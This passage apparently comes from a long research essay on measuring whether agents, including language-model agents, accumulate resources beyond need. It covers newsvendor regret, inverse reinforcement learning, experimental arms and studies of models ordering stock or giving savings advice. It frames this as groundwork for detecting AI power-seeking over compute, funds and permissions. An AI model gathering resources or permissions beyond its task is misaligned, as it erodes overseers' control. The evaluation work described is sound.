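Any stock from 65 to 85 has a regret of at most 2, so an agent in that range gains little from being more exact, and a single reading near 75 doesn't show whether it calculated or guessed. Regret also doesn't show the direction of an error, since stocks of 60 and 90 both have a regret of 4.5. And it doesn't distinguish steady excess from erratic buying. An agent that alternates between 55 and 95 has an average excess of zero, but its regret is 8 each time, the same as that of an agent that always buys 95.

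*Need sensitivity* is how much the agent's stock changes when the need, the uncertainty or the costs change. The observer can measure it by dividing the change in the agent's stock by the change in the baseline. When the late price falls from 4 to 1.25, the baseline falls from 75 to 20. An agent whose stock falls from 90 to 35 has a need sensitivity of 1, and an agent that buys 90 at both prices scores 0. This score does not detect when an agent holds too much by the same amount in every condition.

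The observer can also work backward from the stock to the *implied cost or belief* that would make it optimal. A stock of 90 is optimal for an agent that believes the late price is 10, but that belief is badly wrong if the price is really 4.

### One stock, several explanations

The late price is only one input that could explain the 90 credits. The same stock is optimal at the true price if the agent thinks the job may take up to 120 credits, or if it expects each leftover credit to be worth 0.67. It is also optimal for a risk-averse agent with exponential utility and *a* = 0.048, about half as cautious as the agent with *a* = 0.1 in the saving example.

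*Structural Estimation of the Newsvendor Model* (Olivares, Terwiesch and Cassorla, 2008) studied 258 heart operations at a hospital that had to reserve operating-room time before it knew how long each operation would take. Reserving too much time left the room idle, and reserving too little made the staff work late. The hospital reserved 338 minutes on average, but the operations took an average of 367, and about 63% of them ran over. A rational newsvendor would accept that many overruns if an idle minute cost about 1.7 times as much as a minute of overrun, because 0.63/0.37 is about 1.7. A fuller model that allows for differences between operations gives a ratio of about 1.6.

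That figure assumes that the hospital's forecasts were unbiased, but other researchers had found that surgical services tend to underestimate how long operations take. When Olivares and colleagues assumed forecasts 20% too low, the ratio fell to 0.5, which makes an overrun twice as costly as idle time. They also fixed the ratio at a value from another study, in which overruns cost 75% more than idle time, and estimated that the hospital's forecasts were about 85% of the true durations. The reservations could therefore have come from a hospital that placed a high cost on idle rooms or from one that underestimated how long operations take, and the data could not distinguish the two without outside information.

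With the costs fixed, the forecasts for emergency operations were almost unbiased. A surgeon doesn't have to understate the length of an emergency operation to get it on the schedule, so Olivares and colleagues suspect that surgeons deliberately shorten their estimates for other operations.

### Goals that fit any behavior

*Inverse reinforcement learning* is the study of how to infer an agent's goal, expressed as a reward function, from its behavior. Its results show how serious the problem becomes when the observer knows neither the agent's goal nor how rational the agent is.

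Armstrong and Mindermann divide an agent into a reward function and a *planner*, which turns rewards into actions and contains all of the agent's biases. They prove that for any behavior and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that behavior, because a planner can produce the same actions whatever the reward. An agent that always buys 100 credits may want nothing and buy 100 out of habit. It may want above all to buy 100 and be good at getting what it wants. Or it may want above all to avoid buying 100 and always do the opposite of what it wants.

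The last explanation is absurd, but a preference for simple explanations may not rule it out. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes an explanation. They argue that degenerate explanations like this one are among the simplest available, and that every sensible explanation has a counterpart of similar complexity with the opposite goal. The argument is partly informal, because the length of a program depends on the programming language, but it suggests that an observer can't infer an agent's goal from its behavior and a preference for simplicity alone.

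An observer can learn more about an agent's reward function if they may assume that the agent acts optimally. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that the agent's behavior in one environment is consistent with many reward functions, but each further environment rules some out. An experimenter who can design environments freely needs only a few to identify the reward function as fully as possible. No experiment can determine the units of reward, which are arbitrary, or rule out that the agent is indifferent to everything, since an indifferent agent could behave in any way.

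According to *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the observer can use several agents that share a goal but face different environments, or perhaps a single agent that adapts as its environment changes. This works only if the assumption about the agent's rationality is roughly right. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out how far behavior can depart from each standard assumption before the inferred reward becomes wrong.

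### Narrowing the explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about the agent's goal or its planning that observation can't supply. An experimenter testing an artificial agent writes its instructions and can reasonably take the assumptions from those. If the instructions tell the agent to finish the job at the lowest average cost, the experimenter can set the payoffs to match. The scores then measure departures from the instructions, which may be rational for an agent with some other goal.

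The experimenter can also reduce mistaken beliefs by stating the prices and the range of needs, and can ask the agent what it believes before it buys. Deb and Krishnan graded both their models' stated beliefs and their actions. Suppose an agent buys 90 credits after saying that the job could take anything up to 110. The best stock for that belief is 82.5, so the belief explains half of the 15 extra credits and leaves the other half unexplained. This division may be wrong, however, because the stated belief may not be the one that guided the purchase.

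Varying the conditions can test why an agent holds a stock of 90 credits without relying on what the agent says. Each of the four explanations predicts a different result when the late price changes.

| Why the agent buys 90 credits at a late price of 4 | Its stock at a late price of 8 | Its stock at a late price of 1.25 |
|---|---|---|
| It thinks the late price is 10, whatever anyone tells it | 90 | 90 |
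| It thinks the job may take up to 120 credits | 105 | 24 |
| It thinks a leftover credit will be worth 0.67 | 95 | 43 |
| It is risk averse | 95 | 55 |

Lowering the price to 1.25 distinguishes all four explanations. Raising it to 8 would not distinguish the last two, and most agents vary too much from run to run for the observer to tell 90 from 95. Amin and Singh similarly recommend choosing conditions that help distinguish between explanations. They show that when an experimenter can use only certain environments, picking the most informative one at each step works nearly as well as the best possible selection.

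### Five conditions and three agents

An experiment on stockpiling could use five conditions, or *arms*, with the same agent and the same job:

- **Need known.** The experimenter tells the agent that the job will take exactly 50 credits.
- **Need uncertain.** The job may take anything from 0 to 100 credits.
- **Forecast supplied.** A reliable report reveals whether the need is above or below 50.
- **Cheap late purchase.** The need is uncertain again, but the late price is 1.25.
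- **No further task.** The last job is over and all credits are about to expire, but the agent can still buy more at the early price.

The table compares three invented agents. The hedger buys the best stock in every arm. The padder always buys 25 credits more than the hedger, and the grabber always buys 100. Each entry gives the agent's stock, with its regret in parentheses. For the forecast arm, both numbers are averages over the two possible reports.

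| Arm | Hedger | Padder | Grabber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need known | 50 (0) | 75 (25) | 100 (50) |
| Need uncertain | 75 (0) | 100 (12.5) | 100 (12.5) |
| Forecast supplied | 62.5 (0) | 87.5 (18.75) | 100 (31.25) |
| Cheap late purchase | 20 (0) | 45 (3.9) | 100 (40) |
| No further task | 0 (0) | 25 (25) | 100 (100) |

An observer testing the agents only under uncertainty could not tell the padder from the grabber, because both buy 100 credits. The padder, like the hedger, has a need sensitivity of 1 between any two arms, so an observer who used only that score would find no fault with it. The grabber has a need sensitivity of 0. It buys 12.5 credits too many when the report points to the upper half, for a regret of 6.25, and 62.5 too many when the report points to the lower half, for a regret of 56.25.

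When late credits are cheap, the grabber is easier to identify because its regret rises from 12.5 to 40, but the padder's regret falls from 12.5 to 3.9. Excess stock is the better score in this arm because it is still 25 credits, as in the other arms.

### Why the known need is the most telling

When the agent is uncertain how many credits a job will need, an observer can always explain a larger stock by supposing that the agent fears a shortage more. This explanation works only if the job might need the extra credits. If the job will certainly need 50, the agent has no reason to buy a fifty-first, however bad a shortage would be.

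Risk aversion can't justify the extra credit either, because an agent with 50 credits faces no risk. All four agents that bought 90 credits under uncertainty would buy exactly 50 here if they believed the announcement. Ten extra credits add 10 to the bill here, compared with 2 when the need is uncertain, so a careless agent has more reason to get the number right.

The need is also known in the arm with no further task, where it is zero. But an agent that buys nothing after its last job may just have stopped acting, whereas one that buys exactly 50 credits for a job that takes 50 has shown that it can respond to the need.

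Researchers have run a similar test on people. In the Beer Distribution Game, each player fills orders from one customer and places orders with one supplier. *When Less Leads to More*, by Dogan and Sterman, describes a version in which the final customers order four cases every week, and every player knows it. According to *I'm not hoarding, I'm just stocking up before the hoarders get here*, players in such a game have no rational motive to hoard, because they don't compete for supplies, supply is unlimited, and nothing is random. Yet almost everyone ordered far too much. MIT Sloan reports that 22% of the players placed orders more than 25 times customer demand.

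However, most players supply other players rather than the final customers, and those other players may panic. *Order Stability in Supply Chains* (2004) calls extra inventory held against other people's mistakes "coordination stock", and finds that it makes orders less volatile. A player who expects erratic orders may therefore have a good reason to hold some extra, but nowhere near 25 weeks' worth. Someone testing an artificial agent can remove this reason by making sure that no other agent can change how much it needs or interrupt its supply.

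### False verdicts

Even with a known need, an agent may hold extra because it distrusts the announcement. Suppose it thinks there is a probability *d* that the announcement is worthless and that the job could take anything from 0 to 100 credits. With a stock *s* between 50 and 100, its chance of having enough is

1 − *d* + *d* × *s*/100.

At a late price of 4, the agent wants this chance to be at least 75%, and 50 credits are enough for that unless *d* is above one half. The padder's 75 credits would be justified only if the agent disregarded the announcement completely. At a late price of 40, a 10% doubt would be enough to justify them. The experimenter should therefore keep the late price low in this arm, and could first run a few jobs in which the announcement proves correct.

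An agent may also be saving for tasks that the experimenter doesn't plan to give it, like the agent in the earlier two-job calculation. The known need helps here too. An agent that can buy credits for the next job at the same early price gains nothing by buying them now. But if it expects to pay 4 per credit next time, an extra credit breaks even at a 25% chance of being needed. The experimenter can remove this reason to save by announcing that leftovers expire with the job.

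Rounding up can also look like hoarding. An agent that rounds every purchase up to the next hundred buys 100 credits when it needs 50, as the grabber does. If the experimenter repeats the arm with a known need of 200, the rounding agent buys 200 and has no excess, the padder buys 225, and the grabber still buys 100.

Anchoring is harder to spot. Olivares and colleagues cite an experiment by Cachon and Schweitzer (2000) in which people solving newsvendor problems stayed too close to the average need. Suppose an agent moves only halfway from the average need of 50 to the best stock. It buys 62.5 credits at a late price of 4, which is 12.5 too few, and 35 at a late price of 1.25, which is 15 too many. An observer who ran only the arm with the late price of 1.25 would call it a hoarder. Running both arms shows that the agent buys too few credits in one and too many in the other, whereas the padder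 has 25 too many in each.

An observer can also use the wrong baseline. Suppose early credits were free and an agent took 1,000. An observer who still measured from a baseline of 75 would report an excess of 925, though the agent's regret would be zero.

The shape of the payoff matters as much. If an all-or-nothing job is worth 150 and the agent can't buy late, a stock of 100 is justified under uncertainty. An observer who assumed the agent could buy late would report that it held 25 credits too many. When the need is known to be 50, the best stock is 50 under either payoff.

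Experimenters can look for such mistakes with controls. In their Linux benchmark, Azarm and colleagues used human labels to correct the AI judge's errors, and each model's estimated rate of power-seeking was then between 0 and about 5%. They also ran a positive control with prompts that explicitly called for power-seeking, and their method detected it every time. This control shows that a test can detect power-seeking, but not whether it wrongly flags an agent that is only hedging. To check that, the experimenter can run the reference policy through the same environment and score it like any other agent. A substantial excess would mean that something is wrong with the baseline or the scoring.

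### Agents that can't find the exact optimum

An exact optimum may be an unfair standard for a real agent, because thinking takes time and computing power. It would be foolish, for example, to spend 10 credits' worth of computing to save 2 credits. *Resource rationality*, which Armstrong and Mindermann attribute to Griffiths and colleagues (2015), includes the resources used for thinking in the optimization, so the standard becomes the best that the agent can do with limited computation.

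In the credit example, the cost of calculation turns the baseline into a range. If working out the exact answer would cost *k*, an agent should settle for a rough stock whose regret is at most *k*, which means any stock within √(50*k*) of 75. If *k* is 5, the range is 59 to 91. An agent that will face the same decision a hundred times can spread that cost over all of them. The cost per decision is then 0.05, and the range shrinks to between 73 and 77.

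This defense is much weaker when the agent knows its need, because it only has to read the number 50 and buy that many credits. Even with an allowance of 2 for the effort, the acceptable stocks run only from about 49 to 52. Limited computation therefore can't excuse the padder for buying 75 credits when it knows it needs 50, though it might excuse the 100 credits it buys under uncertainty.

An observer who can choose the cost of thinking, *k*, freely can also use it to explain any stock. With *k* at 12.5, every stock from 50 to 100 is acceptable under uncertainty. The observer should therefore fix *k* in advance, for example from the price of the computing time the calculation takes. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that accounting for the cost of thinking could in theory recast many human biases as efficient use of limited computation, but they think this would be extremely difficult in practice.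 They add that, when applied to people, the approach wrongly assumes that human goals are roughly the same as evolution's. Artificial agents may be easier to assess in one respect, because an experimenter can measure how much computation they use and what it costs.

### Inferring prudence from saving

An experimenter can announce prices and odds but has to infer how cautious the agent is. In *Prudential Saving*, Bostian and Heinzel (2011) tried to infer people's prudence from how much they saved. Twenty students at the University of Virginia each considered between 30 and 60 scenarios that offered an income now and another later, with either the later income or the interest rate uncertain. In each scenario, they decided how much of the first income to save. Each student then drew two scenarios at random and received real money for them in two payments. The payments were 2 days apart in one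 session, 7 days apart in another and 14 days apart in the other two.

For each student, Bostian and Heinzel looked for the preferences whose best savings came closest to the student's actual savings. They found no usable estimate for three of the twenty. One of these students saved the whole first income in every scenario, and the other two hardly varied their savings. The grabber's preferences would be hard to estimate too, because a stock that never changes gives almost no information about caution.

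Bostian and Heinzel report a mean relative prudence of 3.90, with a standard deviation of 2.82, after excluding two extreme cases, though the fifteen individual estimates they list average 3.7. Those estimates range from 0.13 to 10.19 and are listed without standard errors. The method also assumes that people are prudent, so it can't be used to test whether they are.

Even this much variation need not move a baseline far. In the earlier saving example, the agent had about 100 credits to use per period and faced a later need with a standard deviation of 20. For small risks, its extra saving is roughly

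relative prudence × variance / (4 × credits used per period),

which with these numbers equals its relative prudence. An agent with a prudence of 3.9 should carry about 154 credits instead of 150. One standard deviation either way in prudence gives a range from 151 to 157. If the standard deviation of the need doubled to 40, the range would widen to between 154 and 177.

The inference in the other direction is more fragile. Bostian and Heinzel's model fit every student's choices very poorly until they allowed for what the students were spending outside the laboratory. Bostian and Heinzel had not asked about this spending, so they assumed $1,620 a month, based on the university's estimate of living costs, and scaled it to the length of each wait. When they used $1,620 for everyone instead of scaling it, many of the estimates changed substantially.

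An artificial agent may likewise have resources that the observer doesn't know about. Suppose it saves 4 extra credits in the example above. An observer who thinks it has 100 credits to use per period will infer a relative prudence of 4. But if the agent can also draw 100 credits per period from another account, the same saving implies a relative prudence of 8.

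## What language-model agents do when the rational stock is known

Researchers have begun to give language models stocking problems whose best answer is known or can be estimated. Most of these problems are set in shops and warehouses, where a model has to order goods before it knows how many its customers will want.

### One purchase at two prices

*Large Language Newsvendor* (Liu, Chen and Zhong, 2025) tested GPT-4, GPT-4o and LLaMA-8B on the simplest version of the problem. Demand was equally likely to be anything from 1 to 300 units. Each unit sold for 12 francs, and unsold units were worthless. In one condition a unit cost 3 francs, so the critical fractile was 0.75 and the best order was 225, as in the credit example with every quantity tripled. In the other a unit cost 9 francs, so the fractile was 0.25 and the best order was 75. The models ordered for 15 rounds, with feedback on demand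 and profit after each round, and Liu and colleagues ran each condition ten times.

People who face this problem tend to order too little when the profit margin is high and too much when it is low. The models made both mistakes. The table compares the models with people in Cachon and Schweitzer's experiment. The last column gives the average profit from placing the average order every round.

| Who ordered | Order at a cost of 3 (best: 225) | Order at a cost of 9 (best: 75) | Need sensitivity | Profit at a cost of 9 (best: 114) |
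|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 182 | 175 | 0.05 | −85 |
| GPT-4o | 176 | 169 | 0.05 | −60 |
| LLaMA-8B | 148 | 158 | −0.07 | −24 |
| People | 177 | 134 | 0.29 | 45 |

The best order falls by 150 units between the two conditions, but GPT-4's order fell by only 7. At the low margin, all three models would have done better by ordering nothing.

Risk aversion can't explain this, because a cautious newsvendor orders less than the best amount at either margin. Anchoring on average demand explains only part of it. An agent that starts from the average of 150 and adjusts too little should order between 75 and 150 units at the low margin, but all three models ordered more than 150. The models often gave "balance" as a reason in their written explanations. After a round of high demand, GPT-4o ordered 230 units at the low margin and described this as balancing profit against inventory risk.

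Liu and colleagues emphasize that GPT-4's excess at the low margin was 70% larger than people's, but the human figures in the table match those for people who saw the high margin first. The anchoring scores listed for people who saw the low margin first imply average orders of about 168 at the high margin and 170 at the low one, so these people were as insensitive to the cost as the models were.

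In a separate test, where demand followed a bell-shaped curve, the best order was 184 at the high margin and 117 at the low margin. GPT-4 ordered 181 and 176, so anyone who tested only the high margin would have wrongly concluded that it had solved the problem.

### What a formula changes

In further experiments, the prompt included the formula for the critical fractile. For the original range of demand, Liu and colleagues report how the errors changed from round to round but not their size. For a range of 901 to 1,200 units, where the best orders are 1,125 and 975, they report average orders of 1,126 and 976 for GPT-4o, 1,112 and 980 for GPT-4, and 1,002 and 1,001 for LLaMA-8B. The need sensitivities are therefore 1.00, 0.88 and 0.01.

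The paper concludes that the biases persist even when the models have the formula. This is clearly true of LLaMA-8B, which in one case used the wrong ratio, 0.25, and multiplied average demand by it. But GPT-4's errors shrank from 43 and 100 units to 13 and 5, and GPT-4o's almost disappeared. The paper reports errors as percentages of the best order, which makes LLaMA-8B's shortfall of 123 units look small, at 11%.

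The higher range was meant to remove risk, since every possible outcome there is profitable. But an unsold unit still costs as much as before, so the best order is at the same point in the range. The formula is the more likely cause of the improvement, but this isn't certain because the range changed at the same time. Ding and colleagues saw a similar jump when they gave a small model the odds it needed.

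GPT-4o's original error therefore looks like a miscalculated hedge. When demand rose, all three models raised their orders from the hundreds to about a thousand, but without the formula they failed to account for the cost of misjudging demand.

Liu and colleagues infer a broader "paradox of intelligence" from GPT-4's tendency to calculate the best order and then adjust it. Three models are too few to support such a general conclusion. GPT-4o, the newer of the two OpenAI models, also had the same need sensitivity as GPT-4 when it was not given the formula.

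### Anchoring, framing and hindsight

Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *AIM-Bench*, tested five models on several inventory problems, starting with the newsvendor. They measured anchoring with a factor *α*, defined by

order = average demand + (1 − *α*) × (best order − average demand).

An agent with *α* = 0 orders the best amount, and one with *α* = 1 orders the average demand. At a high margin, GPT-4.1 scored 0.405, and GPT-4o scored 1 and 0.925 under two wordings of the task. DeepSeek-V3 scored 1.375, meaning its order was on the opposite side of the average from the best amount. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite did not anchor on the average. Qwen-2.5-72B scored 0.70 and 0.74 under the two wordings, but about 0.25 under both when the prompt asked for slower, more reflective reasoning, so at least part of its error came from careless calculation.

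These scores all come from the high-margin condition. A model that always places the same large order could also do well there, so Gemini's result doesn't show that it would order less if the margin fell.

One wording asked the models to maximize profit, and the other asked them to minimize the gap between their profit and what they could have earned with perfect information. The best order quantity is the same under both wordings, but people often take more risks when a choice is described in terms of losses. Zhao and colleagues found no such reversal in the models.

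The two newsvendor studies disagree about *demand chasing*, the habit of moving an order toward the last round's demand even though each round is independent. *AIM-Bench* found less of it in models than in people, while *Large Language Newsvendor* found far more. In one condition of the latter study, GPT-4o moved toward the last demand every time after its largest errors, compared with 17% for people. The studies measure chasing differently, which may explain some of the conflict. *AIM-Bench* uses the correlation between an order and the previous demand, while *Large Language Newsvendor* counts how often the order moves toward that demand. An agent whose orders vary at random will often seem to chase demand on the second measure, because after an unusually high order, both the demand and the next order will probably be lower.

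In a longer problem, the models replenished a stock over many periods with uncertain demand and delivery times. GPT-4.1 held 2.4 periods' worth of demand on average and ran out in 25% of periods. Qwen-2.5-72B held 6.8 periods' worth but still ran out in 26%, and its average cost was 649, compared with 332 for GPT-4.1. Its extra stock looks more like a result of bad timing than of caution, because caution should have reduced the shortages.

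Zhao and colleagues also measured how far each order was from the best order in hindsight, computed from the actual demand and delivery dates. The distance was 467 for GPT-4.1 and 608 for Qwen. Like other comparisons with a hindsight optimum, these distances can't show how much of the error the models could have avoided. They also don't show whether the models ordered too much or too little.

The reference may also contain a mistake. Each order should cover demand from its own arrival until *b*/(*h* + *b*) of the way to the next delivery, where *h* is the cost of storing a unit for a period and *b* is the cost of making a customer wait. The paper gives the fraction as *h*/(*h* + *b*), which would mean covering less demand when shortages cost more. This may be only a misprint, but if the program has the same error, its reference orders are too small whenever shortages cost more than storage,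 and the models look more prone to overstocking than they are.

All five models did badly in the Beer Distribution Game. Zhao and colleagues measured this by dividing the variability of orders at one stage by the variability at the stage nearer the customer. Gemini, which did best on the newsvendor problem, had the highest ratios, 19 and 29. Giving the models information about their partners cut Qwen's ratios from 14 and 23 to 4 and 11, which suggests that much of the erratic ordering was a response to uncertainty about the other players. But the ratio measures swings in orders, and a player can order erratically without holding too much stock on average.

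### InventoryBench

*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) presents the largest comparison, InventoryBench, which contains 1,320 problems. In each, an agent manages a single product for about a year, starting with no stock and five past demand figures. Demand follows invented patterns in 720 problems and real sales at the clothing chain H&M in the other 600. Deliveries arrive at once, after four weeks, or after one to three weeks with a one-in-four chance that the order is lost. Customers who find the shelf empty buy nothing. A missed sale costs 1, 4 or 19 times as much as storing a unit for a week, which gives critical fractiles of 0.50, 0.80 and 0.95.

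An agent's score is its profit divided by what it would earn if it sold every unit customers want and had none left over. A score of 1 is usually impossible because, when delivery is slow, no orders can arrive in the first weeks. In *SabreAgent*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) calculate that a planner who knew all future demand and deliveries would average 0.87. Any loss counts as zero, so an agent that overstocks until its storage costs exceed its income scores the same as one that never orders anything.

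Baek and colleagues compared a simple rule with Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5 Mini. The rule estimates demand from all past data, tops the stock up to a target and caps the size of each order. The models either ordered directly, revised the rule's order, or supplied the forecast that the rule used. The table gives the results for Gemini 3 Flash, which did best overall, and for three other references.

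| Method | All problems | Immediate delivery | Four-week delivery | Uncertain delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule alone | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.15 |
| Model alone | 0.49 | 0.78 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Model revises the rule's order | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| Rule uses the model's forecast | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.44 | 0.24 |
| Best constant target, chosen in hindsight | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| SabreAgent | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.57 | 0.49 |
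| Planner who knows the future | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.69 |

All three models scored at least slightly higher than the rule when they ordered directly. Gemini's advantage came mainly from cases where deliveries were uncertain, because it could infer that an order had been lost and the rule could not. Gemini did worse than the rule when every delivery took four weeks. It then had to track several outstanding orders at once, which Baek and colleagues report models can struggle to do. The information was available, so this was a failure of calculation.

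The models responded to changes in need. When demand trended upward and deliveries were certain, Gemini scored 0.75 and the rule 0.63. But when demand fluctuated around a constant average, Gemini scored 0.65 and the rule 0.80. Baek and colleagues say that models sometimes mistake noise for a lasting shift in demand. An agent that does this is too sensitive to apparent need.

### Almost the same stock at every price

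Baek and colleagues also tested whether the agents held more stock when shortages cost more. For each method, they measured the share of periods that ended with stock left over.

| Method | Fractile 0.50 | Fractile 0.80 | Fractile 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule alone | 47% | 53% | 60% |
| Rule uses the model's forecast | 59% | 64% | 69% |
| Model revises the rule's order | 67% | 71% | 74% |
| Model alone | 74% | 75% | 76% |

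Slow and lost deliveries kept these shares from matching the fractile exactly. When a missed sale became 19 times as costly, even the rule's share rose by only 13 percentage points, but Gemini's rose by less than 3. The more control Gemini had over the final order, the less the stock responded to the cost of a shortage.

In this respect Gemini is closer to the invented grabber than to the padder, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because the share counts a period with one unit left over the same as a period with a thousand. The quantities may have changed more than the shares did.

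The rule is also a poor baseline for judging whether Gemini held too much. It ran out of stock in 40% of periods even when a missed sale cost 19 times as much as storage, and it earned less than Gemini overall. So some of Gemini's extra stock was probably worth having, especially when orders could disappear. Gemini's stock is harder to defend at a fractile of 0.50, where a leftover costs as much as a missed sale.

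In these problems, unlike in the two-job credit example, carrying stock for later has little value because orders are free. *SabreAgent* proves that when orders are free and delivery is immediate, planning for later weeks is never a reason to order more than the critical fractile of the current week's demand.

### Writing the rule instead of placing the orders

SabreAgent, from a team at the Chinese retailer JD.com, uses a language model only before the problems begin. The model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reads each product description and estimates how demand will vary over the year, predicting higher demand for a winter coat in winter, for example. It also proposed the form of the ordering rule for uncertain deliveries. Ordinary statistical programs then make the forecasts and place every order.

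SabreAgent scored 0.63 without seeing the future, and no policy can score more than 0.87, so the best score a rational agent could achieve without foresight is between 0.63 and 0.87. Gemini ordering alone scored 0.49, well short of what was possible with its information. The comparison slightly favors SabreAgent because, as its designers acknowledge, results on the test problems influenced two of their design choices.

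Most of the improvement comes from conventional methods. Without either of the model's contributions, the program scores 0.618, more than any of the ten published methods it was compared with. Those ten also scored less than a constant target that someone could only have chosen in hindsight. Letting DeepSeek-V4-Flash adjust the finished program's orders each week in 124 of the problems had mixed results. The adjustments clearly lowered the score by 0.030 for real products with four-week delivery and raised it by 0.010 for real products with uncertain delivery.

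Other researchers have divided the work in the same way. *LLMs Can Design Near-Optimal OR Algorithms* (2026) tests models on writing reusable rules for inventory and queueing problems in operations research (OR). Barati and Hu include a method in which a model chooses a strategy once per episode and a fixed program carries it out, though they don't present it as a replacement for specialized controllers. A model that can help write a good rule may still order badly when it decides week by week, so poor orders are weak evidence that it doesn't understand the problem.

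### Advice on how much to save

Money is closer than winter coats to the resources that worry AI safety researchers. In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) examined GPT-5.2's advice on how much to save. They collected requests for financial advice from about 950 American adults, then simulated 1,000 people who followed the model's advice every year from age 22. For each simulated person, they drew a request each year from someone of similar age, income and employment status and updated any figures in it to match the simulated person. A second model turned the advice into amounts to spend and save.

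The baseline was a *life-cycle model*, which computes the best saving plan for someone who faces unemployment, uncertain income and investment returns, and retirement at 65. It resembles the household models of precautionary saving but has a final year. Choukhmane and colleagues summarized the advice by finding the preferences that would make it optimal. These were a relative risk aversion of 5.3, which is within the usual range, and an unusually high discount factor of 1.034. A discount factor above 1 means caring more about the future than the present. At 1.034, satisfaction 30 years from now would count about 2.7 times as much as satisfaction today. Gemini 3 Flash and the newer GPT-5.6 Terra gave similar results.

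A saver this patient fails Carroll and Shanker's growth impatience condition if income doesn't grow and savings don't lose value. The best reserve is then finite only because life ends, so an artificial agent that followed the same advice with no final period would have no target at which to stop saving.

The figure shows what someone would have to value for the advice to be rational, which isn't necessarily what GPT-5.2 values. Choukhmane and colleagues suggest that the model may recommend high targets because people usually save less than advisers tell them to. A wish to leave money to heirs could also explain the high targets, but few of the requests mentioned such a wish.

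The advice also relied heavily on rules of thumb. Of the recommended saving rates, 31% were multiples of 10%. In retirement, more than 98% of recommended withdrawals were at most 4% of assets, in line with a rule popular among financial advisers, but withdrawals that small were almost never optimal in the life-cycle model. Rounding a saving rate may do little harm, but the withdrawal rule does more, because it leaves retirees with savings they could have spent.

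Under GPT-5.2's advice, a person built up a large reserve but hardly used it after losing a job. Income fell by about half, and the spending GPT-5.2 recommended fell by a similar percentage, even when the person had plenty of savings. In the life-cycle model, spending barely falls after a job loss, because covering such a loss is one of the main purposes of a reserve.

That looks like insensitivity to need, although the advice did respond to some details in people's requests. The model recommended saving about 4 percentage points more of income when requests mentioned inflation or recession, and about 10 points less when they mentioned financial hardship. The requests were short and often omitted people's savings, but missing information wasn't the main reason for the apparent insensitivity, since the response to job loss was nearly the same when Choukhmane and colleagues added all the relevant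 figures.

A more structured prompt did help. It instructed the model to act as a professional adviser trained in life-cycle planning and stated assumptions about taxes and investment returns. The implied discount factor fell to 0.99, and spending after a job loss fell less and recovered sooner. As with the newsvendor formula, the model could apply the theory better than it did by default, which explains part of its apparent insensitivity.

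### Savers shaped by their luck

An agent that learns from its own results can also drift away from the right reserve. Kaplowitz (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning and Consumption-Savings Behavior*, simulates households that use *reinforcement learning*, adjusting their behavior according to the rewards they receive. Each household uses a neural network to estimate the future value of its savings. The household starts with the estimates of a fully rational saver and revises them over 50 quarters as its income rises and falls.

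Households that happen to live through more unemployment spend less than others with the same savings and income. This is because their experiences have distorted their estimates of what savings are worth, not because they expect unemployment more often. The learners in Ma and Zhang's model also held different stocks because of their pasts, but they responded correctly to what they knew. These households are making an error, although they seem to return to the rational solution in long simulations.

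Giving the agent a windfall could distinguish this error from a fear of future unemployment. A household that thinks unemployment is likely spends less in general and also spends less of any extra money. In Kaplowitz's simulation, unemployed households that once had little savings spend 50% of a government payment, compared with 34% for those that once had more, even though neither group is short of cash. Studies of American households during the COVID-19 recession found a similar gap, 53% compared with 29%.

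The simulated households are models of people, and the language models in the other studies weren't learning from their own results while they placed orders or gave advice. But if an artificial agent does keep learning this way, two copies could hold different reserves in identical situations because one had worse luck earlier. An experimenter would need to test several copies before attributing an unusually large reserve to the agent's design.

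### Computing power, funds and permissions

No published study appears to have compared the computing power, money or permissions that an agent gathers for its own use with a computed optimum. The savings study comes closest, but in it GPT-5.2 was advising other people about their money. Azarm and colleagues' Linux benchmark and Yang and colleagues' tool scenarios cover permissions, but they compare the agent's permissions with the fewest that would do the job.

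The results for goods may not carry over to resources such as credits and permissions. A shop's leftover stock takes up space and may never sell, while spare credits or permissions can serve many later tasks, so an agent has more reason to keep them. The researchers also told the models to maximize profit and, in the newsvendor studies, stated the cost of each unit. An agent working on a computer often has neither a price for an extra permission nor an instruction to economize.

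The studies also leave out the most informative test, which is to tell a model exactly what demand will be. Neither newsvendor study did this, and InventoryBench always leaves future demand uncertain. GPT-4 ordered about 175 units when it should have ordered 75, but nobody tested whether it would still order 175 if it knew that demand would be exactly 75. Shen and colleagues came closer to this test with their inventory problems. Their model scored near-perfectly when it had the whole problem in writing, which suggests that it could match a known need, but the score measures profit and doesn't show how much stock the model held along the way.
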